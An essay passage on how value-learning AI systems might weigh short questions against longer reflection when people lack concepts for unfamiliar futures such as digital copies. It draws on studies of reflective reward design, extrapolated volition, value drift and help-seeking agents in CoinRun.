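Software could make long conversations inexpensive to run. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps people work out what they want from an AI and then judges the AI's behaviour on their behalf. It is the closest thing in these trials to a value learner that relies on reflection.

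In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a blue agent move around a small grid of orchards, picking apples and collecting rubbish among other agents. Each person said whether its behaviour was respectful, and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features the person was using and suggested others that they might consider. People who changed their minds could go back and revise their judgements. Next, the system showed the person the case it found hardest to predict, measured by

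U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

U was 1 if the model gave the two labels equal probability and 0.1 if it was 95% sure of one. The finished judge was a language model given the whole conversation. The second study used the same procedure with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another.

Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 cases, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted labels it had not seen. They compared it with a version that used the same kind of examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. In the orchard study, the reflective version scored 68% and the plain one 59%, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. This was an advantage of 9 percentage points (plausible range 5 to 13). With the car, the scores were 65% and 53%, an advantage of 12 points (plausible range 4 to 27).

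People gave their labels after the dialogue, which is a serious problem. Suppose a participant first thinks that respect means staying in your own orchard. The system asks whether collecting rubbish matters too, she decides that it does, and she then labels the agents that tidy up as respectful. A judge that has read the conversation will predict her labels better than one that hasn't, even if the system's question gave her the idea. Several participants said that the suggestions changed their definition of respect. Labels from before the dialogue would have shown how much of the gain came from learning people's views and how much from changing them.

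Most participants probably didn't change their views much, since only 7 of the 21, and 1 of the 9 in the car study, revised their judgements. For the rest, the dialogue may just have drawn out a fuller explanation of what they already thought, which would be useful and fairly harmless.

The researchers also trained simple neural networks on each person's labels alone, which amounts to asking many short questions. With 30 labels per person, the networks were 59% accurate in the orchard study, well below the reflective system, and 79% accurate in the car study, well above it. At the speed people worked, 30 labels in the car study would have taken roughly seven minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18.

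The network had an advantage on the crash dilemmas because it received each one as a list of 26 numbers, so someone had already decided which features might matter. When judging respect, participants disagreed about what mattered. They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair used the same set. The dialogue helped most where there was no agreed list of considerations, which is encouraging for questions about digital minds. However, participants were already familiar with the word "respectful", so the benefit may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. A newer model than GPT-3.5 would be better at finding considerations a person had missed, and probably also better at persuading them to accept some.

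### More than one teacher

After a night's thought, people usually say they would pay 30% to 40% less. Researchers have replicated this effect more often than any other, but they haven't shown that the new answers are better. The gains in consistency and certainty are smaller and less reliable. The evidence for the reflective dialogue comes from two small studies by the same team. Most of the trials were about taps, vaccines, geese and apples, so these results are not evidence that moderate reflection fails with unfamiliar things.

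The coral workshops came closest to teaching something new, and they tested what people had learned. But the Norwegians, like the Dutch with carbon capture, lacked facts rather than concepts. They already had the ideas of an animal, a habitat and damage by fishing. Everyone at the workshops also heard the same presentation. None of these trials taught people a new concept and then checked whether a different teacher would have led them to a different answer.

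Such a trial would not be hard to run. Two teachers would each give a short course on copying, one arguing that a copy is another branch of the same person and the other that it is a new person with inherited memories. Half of the students would take the courses in one order and half in the other. After each course, students would explain the theory and apply it to new cases, so that the researchers could tell who had understood it. The students would then say whether an owner may delete a copy, whether copies should vote, and who should pay them. The twins-and-backup-files experiment, by contrast, would vary only the first description, so it would test the effect of a hint.

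Suppose that after one course, 60% of the branch teacher's students and 25% of the other teacher's would let an owner delete a copy, and that each group then took the other course. If the figures became 44% and 41%, students who understood both theories would be giving much the same answer regardless of which they learned first. If the figures were still 58% and 27%, what many students wanted would have depended on the order of the courses. A value learner that had taught only one of the courses could not determine which of these outcomes would occur, because its students would be informed, consistent and satisfied in either case.

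Agreement would be less reassuring if the two teachers shared a mistake. Both courses assume that a copy either is or is not the same person as the original. Students who took both would never hear the argument that it makes no sense to count persons among copies, and that the law should divide votes and wages in some other way.

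## Whether unfamiliarity justifies longer reflection in a value learner

Teaching people about copies takes time and may change what they want, so the designer of a value learner needs a good reason to do it. One reason is that people cannot understand the question without the teaching. In steps, the argument is:

1. A powerful AI may bring about futures for which people lack the concepts.
2. A short question cannot supply a missing concept.
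3. Longer reflection can supply it.
4. So a value learner should allow longer reflection before it acts on people's answers about such futures.

The argument for longer reflection works only if the value learner can't refuse to bring about anything that people lack the concepts for, or would lose too much by refusing. Armstrong's default penalty encourages roughly this kind of refusal. With digital minds, refusing may well be impossible, because a company could create them whatever the value learner does. But if a rich man wants to run a thousand copies of himself for fun, little is lost by refusing, and the case for long reflection is much weaker.

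Supplying a concept, as lessons about copies do, might create a preference instead of uncovering one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a modern computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could end up entirely off. Nobody could want to know this without having the relevant concepts. The hunter-gatherer could acquire them through long study and might then want to know the answer too, but it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know it all along.

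### The forms that reflection might take

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a case that needs almost no reflection. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks how Fred would want a friendly AI to be coded. Fred would need years of education to answer. He would have to settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different possible versions of him would probably write different AIs. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

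Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should extrapolate this way for all of humanity and act where the predicted wishes agree. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how far they contradict themselves, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before agreeing. At a long distance, they would find the wishes incomprehensible. For most people, a good answer to the copies question is probably at a medium distance, though it might be at a long one if it required giving up the ordinary idea of a person.

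Distance and spread reduce the influence of a predicted wish, and they should do so much faster when the wish is to make something happen than when it is to prevent something. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He revised this part of the plan before he finished writing it, deciding that such rules belonged mainly to a description of a nice place to live and that the starting design should include them only if they didn't make the design harder to improve.

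Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity, Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying a process for finding out what is valuable instead of specifying the values themselves. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the scheme, a designer makes a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which it spends centuries thinking about the good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function the modelled brain comes up with. *Indirect decision theory* uses a similar definition:

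U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

A definition can be exact even if nobody can calculate the result. For example, there is an exact number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, though it is very hard to work out. An AI would have to act on its best guess about U. Christiano did not think the scheme adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible". He later raised the basic worry that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

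A much less ambitious plan appears in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. According to one answer there, it would be enough for AI to give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and to act in ways that keep options open. People, rather than competition between developers, would decide when and how AI should take part in their deliberation. Under this plan, the people who reflect are alive and can change their minds about how to reflect.

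Ord's Long Reflection would also involve real people. MacAskill, who has defended a similar period of reflection, points out the paradox that a society would have to fix some of its institutions in advance to stop anyone from fixing humanity's values too early, and those institutions might be the wrong ones.

Wei Dai wants to understand philosophical reasoning before anyone relies on it. He doesn't think it is enough for an AI to follow each person's own wishes about reflection, because many people have preferences about how to form their values that seem terrible to him. He has a small hope that some philosophical method will eventually look clearly right to most philosophically sophisticated people, as the methods of mathematics and science now do. If none does, he thinks the world will probably need to coordinate to prevent competition from locking in values too early.

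### What short questions can repair without reflection

Unfamiliarity is one reason to distrust quick answers. Others are that people may have their facts wrong, contradict themselves, or have bad values that reflection might improve. To compare these reasons fairly, we should first apply the remedies available within the short-question method, then see which problems remain for reflection to address.

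Factual errors give the least reason for longer reflection. If an AI knows that the diamond is in box B, Fred doesn't need to reflect, and Armstrong's procedure would filter out his mistake. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* includes a harder case, in which Bob might wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting this might change what he thinks should be done without changing his basic values. But Bob might also have formed his idea of a person while confused about the nature of consciousness, and if he had understood it fully, he might not have defined persons in terms of "the human kind". A filter can't correct this confusion as easily as the belief about fetuses, because Bob would need to understand a new account of consciousness before he could say what makes something a person. The problems left after filtering are therefore largely missing concepts, along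 with facts that nobody has yet, such as how it feels to be a copy.

The short-question method can weight inconsistent preferences and add them up into a single ranking, but if the weights were based on an arbitrary starting number, the ranking depends on that number too. Longer reflection may not do much better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if people can't work out which of two basic values should win from what they now know about the world, they couldn't do so with perfect knowledge either. Someone who values both the freedom to copy oneself and fair elections could spend years learning exactly how much of each a proposed law would sacrifice, and still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

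Bad values are the strongest reason for longer reflection even on familiar questions. A quick answer can be informed, consistent and about something familiar, and still be cruel. Armstrong's procedure leaves cruel values in place unless the person wants strongly enough to be rid of them. Yudkowsky worries that we may look like barbarians to people only a few years from now. His examples of practices that people may come to see as crimes include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Giving less weight to extreme cases would not help with either, because both are ordinary.

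However, this reason for reflection depends on a standard by which the later values are better, not just different. Dai thinks there may be one, but Armstrong doubts it, so on his view there is no fault to correct. Reflection might also make a bad value worse, since a clever person can build a theory to justify a dislike, and people attached to their prejudices may choose a form of reflection that protects those prejudices.

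When futures are unfamiliar, a system that learns from short questions can give the answers less weight and avoid situations where concepts no longer apply. This works if the system recognises such a situation and can avoid it. It fails for copies that already exist, because any policy towards them depends on the disputed concept. It also fails if respondents don't notice that they lack a concept, and asking more people who lack it won't help.

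People can see this as a failure without believing in moral truth. A respondent who treated copies as parts of the original, and then learns that others see them as offspring, will often admit that she had not understood the question. She is judging by her own standards, so a method meant to represent her values has to take her admission seriously. Unfamiliarity is therefore the strongest reason for longer reflection that a sceptic about moral truth, such as Armstrong, has to accept. If some values really are better than others, the chance to improve bad ones is a stronger reason, because it applies to prisons and farms today as well as to digital minds. The argument from unfamiliarity is much narrower and does not justify weeks of reflection on familiar questions, such as what to have for dinner.

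### How long to reflect

A toy model makes the trade-off between learning and drift explicit. Suppose the error in a person's answer after T weeks of reflection is

E(T) = u/(1 + T) + 0.1T

where u measures how badly they misunderstand the question at the start. The first term shrinks as they learn. The second grows by 0.1 a week and represents value drift, which means changes that their starting values would not endorse. The error is lowest when the two effects balance, at

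T = √(10u) − 1

or at zero if this is negative. For an unfamiliar question with u = 1, the best length is about 2.2 weeks, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.53. After nine weeks the error is back to 1, so the person might as well have answered immediately. For a familiar question with u = 0.04, the best length is zero, and even one week of reflection would triple the error from 0.04 to 0.12.

The best length of reflection depends heavily on the rate of drift, which nobody has measured. If drift adds 0.01 a week instead of 0.1, the best length for the unfamiliar question is nine weeks and the error falls to 0.19. If it adds 0.2, the best length is about 1.2 weeks and the error is 0.69. The model is too crude to apply to centuries of thought, since the rate of drift is unlikely to stay constant for that long.

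Some misunderstanding might survive any amount of teaching. Suppose 0.4 of the initial error comes from a mistake that every available teacher shares, so reflection can reduce only the other 0.6. The best length is then about 1.4 weeks, and the lowest error is 0.79. Reflection still helps, but it removes less than half as much error as before. A value learner should also compare these figures with the loss from avoiding the situation altogether. If that loss is only 0.3 on the same scale, avoiding the situation is better than reflecting for two weeks with an error of 0.53.

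All of this assumes there is a correct answer to measure the error against, which someone who thinks people construct their values may deny. They could still measure misunderstanding, for example by testing whether people can explain two rival accounts of copying. They could also measure drift by asking people at the start which changes in themselves they would accept. But adding the two measures makes no sense until someone decides how much unwanted change is worth accepting for a better understanding.

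### Drift and persuasive arguments

Armstrong accepts that what people would conclude after very long reflection is often related to what they want now, but he objects that their values may drift, or may wander at random until they happen to settle. If he is right, a simulated philosopher who has stopped changing his mind after 500 years may just have reached a view that is hard to leave, so his stability is poor evidence that his answer is good.

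Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods or obvious errors in logic, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. He might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterward he would say it had opened his eyes. To know what his reflective self would value, he first has to decide whether that self should read the book.

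One possible test, which Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman, is whether the same method could have persuaded the person of anything. If a speaker could have used the same tricks to convince an audience of the opposite view, the audience's agreement shouldn't count for much. But people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few think this discredits their attachment. The egoist novel would pass the test anyway if its content is what persuades readers.

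A designer could reduce the danger by limiting what people reflect on. Someone learning about copies needs to read only enough to understand the available ways of thinking about them, not every persuasive book. The value learner could also ask control questions before and after the lessons, on subjects the lessons should not affect. If people became much less concerned about keeping promises or about cruelty to animals, the lessons probably changed their values as well as their understanding of copying.

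The control questions would have to be far from the subject of the lesson. A student who learns to separate memory from bodily survival might reasonably change her mind about patients with severe dementia, and this could be a sign that she understood the lesson. It is harder to tell understanding from drift when an unfamiliar idea bears on more of a person's other values.

### Different routes to different values

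Even without manipulation, two versions of the same person might end up with different values because they read the same books in a different order. A defender of longer reflection needs a way to decide which version's values count. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right reflection process and finds problems with all of them.

A designer could look for a reflection process that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it, such as giving them full information. But the facts don't settle how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, so people would still have to decide that. The person could instead choose the process using their present attitudes, but they may be torn about this too, and may make a mistake they would want to be able to correct. Using the process they would choose after idealized reflection is circular. Carlsmith compares it to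 choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. It also isn't enough that the person approves of the process after going through it, because brainwashing could produce the same approval.

Adding more checks doesn't help either. Suppose ten copies of someone think for a thousand years, and another ten must approve each step after thinking about it for a thousand years. We can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who checked the second ten.

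Carlsmith's most useful reply is that the different versions may agree on a lot. He doubts that many of his possible reflective selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and none of the remotely plausible ones wants to torture cats. A value learner can act on this agreement without choosing a single best process. In the copies case, nearly everyone's reflective selves would presumably forbid torturing a conscious copy, even if they never agreed on how many votes it should have.

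Where the versions disagree, reflecting could cost people with firm convictions something they consider worth fighting for, as one of Carlsmith's readers pointed out. A woman who is certain that every copy deserves a vote has less reason to trust an unpredictable process than someone who has no view on the question. This is an objection to the argument that people have nothing to lose by reflecting. On that argument, people benefit from following any route if all the routes lead to the same place, and if they don't, no outcome is better than any other.

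Carlsmith ends up treating his possible future selves as advisers he may ignore. If his idealized self turned out to be like the villain Voldemort, he could reject that self's values. A person can decide whether to ignore the advisers when the time comes, but a value learner acting on someone's behalf needs a rule for doing so, and Carlsmith's account doesn't include one.

### The adviser who has lived every life

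Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if fully informed. In the 1980s and 1990s, several others argued that the idea of a fully informed self is incoherent. David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can affect people differently when presented as words, pictures or statistics, and that no way of presenting them is neutral.

David Sobel objected that an adviser would need to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly. But part of what it is like to live in a traditional Amish community is not knowing other ways of life. An adviser who remembers living in a city cannot have that experience, and forgetting the city would make the comparison impossible. Connie Rosati added that someone who had absorbed so many lives might have become a different sort of person, whose wishes the original person has little reason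 to follow. Don Loeb raised related doubts.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with an exaggerated adviser. A fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" recommends a world of light bouncing between tiny machines, which is "kind of like happiness" and probably not conscious, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Joe cannot tell whether his adviser has seen something precious or gone wrong. Yudkowsky would class this advice as long-distance, and he would let it stop people from doing something much more readily than tell them what to create.

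These objections damage a theory that requires full information, but the argument from unfamiliarity requires much less. A respondent only has to understand one question well enough to see what is at stake, just as jurors can judge a burglary case without having been burglars. A group can also divide the relevant experiences among its members.

Part of Sobel's problem comes back with copies, because someone who has lived as one of a thousand copies cannot return to never having been copied. Copying would also offer a strange way around this, since one copy could live among many others while another lived alone, and the two could then compare their experiences. But each would know only one of the lives at first hand, so somebody who knew neither might have to judge between them. This approach would also require researchers to make copies before they knew whether anyone should.

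### Who chooses the lessons, and who gets to reflect

In an online discussion of extrapolated volition, one participant suggested directing people to the website LessWrong until they reasoned well enough, and then asking them again. Another replied that someone else would direct them to church. An AI must choose between such educations before it can work out what a wiser version of a person would say, so it can't use the wiser person's judgement to make that choice.

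Even if the course on copies included every known theory of personal identity, the best account could be one that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith suggests that much wiser people might have the answers to our questions, or might have stopped asking them because they think in other terms. People in 1500, for example, might have expected us to know the best techniques of exorcism by now. "How many people are a thousand copies?" may also be a question that wiser people would no longer ask. This counts against any fixed course, and in favour of giving people enough time to come up with ideas that their teachers did not have.

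Designers also have to decide whose reflection counts. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret points out that the standard version of Yudkowsky's plan extrapolates the wishes only of humans alive now. Digital minds would matter only as far as those humans came to care about them. Some defenders answer that if digital minds deserve consideration, humans will see this on reflection. Moret replies that we would not accept this answer from someone who proposed to extrapolate only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of an AI company, because the risk that they would not come to care about everyone else is too great.

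Moret therefore proposes to take the interests of all sentient beings into account directly. This protects digital minds from human indifference, but it makes the question of how to count copies harder to postpone. Giving each of a thousand copies its own say in the extrapolation would, as with votes, favour whoever can afford the most hardware. Giving them one say between them would mean that the designer had treated them as one person before anybody had begun to reflect.

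To predict what someone would conclude after centuries of living and thinking, an AI might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulation mattered morally as much as a living person. Moret lists detailed simulations among the ways a powerful AI could create suffering digital minds. A virtual philosopher who spends 500 years in a room thinking about how to treat digital minds might be one of them. Having living people do the reflecting avoids this problem but takes much longer.

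### Between a quick answer and centuries of thought

One compromise between one-step questions and a simulated eternity is to teach a concept in several independent ways and keep only the answers on which they all agree. Suppose three courses on copying each have an independent 30% chance of misleading a student on a yes-or-no question. All three will lead to the right answer 34.3% of the time and to the wrong one 2.7% of the time. The value learner then has an answer in only 37% of cases, but about 93% of those answers are right.

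The figures change if the courses share a mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all three are wrong for the same reason, and each course still misleads students 30% of the time overall. The courses now agree in about 74% of cases, but only about 73% of the agreed answers are right, barely more than the 70% from a single course. The shared mistake makes agreement more common but less reliable. A designer should therefore choose teachers from traditions with little in common, even though they will agree less often. If there is no right answer to find, agreement shows only that a person's view doesn't depend on which of these teachers they had, which is still worth knowing.

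Another compromise is to ask people who should decide instead of what the decision should be. Most people who have no idea how to count copies can say which judges, juries, parliaments or experts they would trust to decide, and whether a company that makes money from copies should have any part in the decision. These questions use concepts that people already have, and asking them fits the view in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* that people should control their own process of deliberation.

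But the answers will be only as good as people's judgement about whom to trust, and Dai's worry about their preferences over methods also applies here. A majority might hand the decision to someone who promises to stop the discussion. The missing concept is also needed for the membership rules, because someone has to decide whether copies may sit on the jury. A temporary answer may be good enough. For example, a panel could hear evidence from copies without giving each a vote, and a later panel could change the rule.

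The value learner could also avoid or postpone irreversible choices while people think. Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable. He also wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer, rather than guess, if it finds people's wishes too chaotic. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research programme for systems that detect unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

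Early results show how hard it is for a system to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the program learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the wall. Its training had been equally consistent with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall. Plaut and colleagues then let the program hand control to a mentor when it seemed unsure. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random, and all the methods had moderate success at best. One of the two best gave the program a fixed chance of asking at every moment, so the longer it went without finding the coin, the more likely it was to have asked. According to Plaut, this worked only because running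 to the wall did no harm.

A value learner would have a harder task than the agent in CoinRun, whose mentor knew that the goal was the coin. It would have to notice that "person" no longer has one clear meaning, even when the people it questions haven't noticed. Nobody can tell it how many people a thousand copies of a person count as, so it can only ask them to reflect longer.

Plaut distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. A society that regretted allowing ten copies could not take them back, but it could give each a home, an income and legal protection, which it could not do for ten billion. Limiting the number of copies would therefore keep more options open than limiting copying itself, although even ten copies would have to live with a decision that other people made for them.

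Yudkowsky trusts a "no" more than a "yes", but this helps less once copies exist, because a designer can describe almost any policy towards them as preventing something worse. Even if a value learner postponed every other question, it would still have to decide whether the copies keep running while people think.

Waiting is also difficult if others don't wait. If a developer delays for two years so that people can consider digital minds, a competitor may create a billion of them in the meantime. This is why the plan in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* requires that competition not set the timetable, and why Dai falls back on global coordination. No method of questioning people can provide that coordination; governments and companies would have to agree on how long to wait and on what they would do if time ran out before people had made up their minds.
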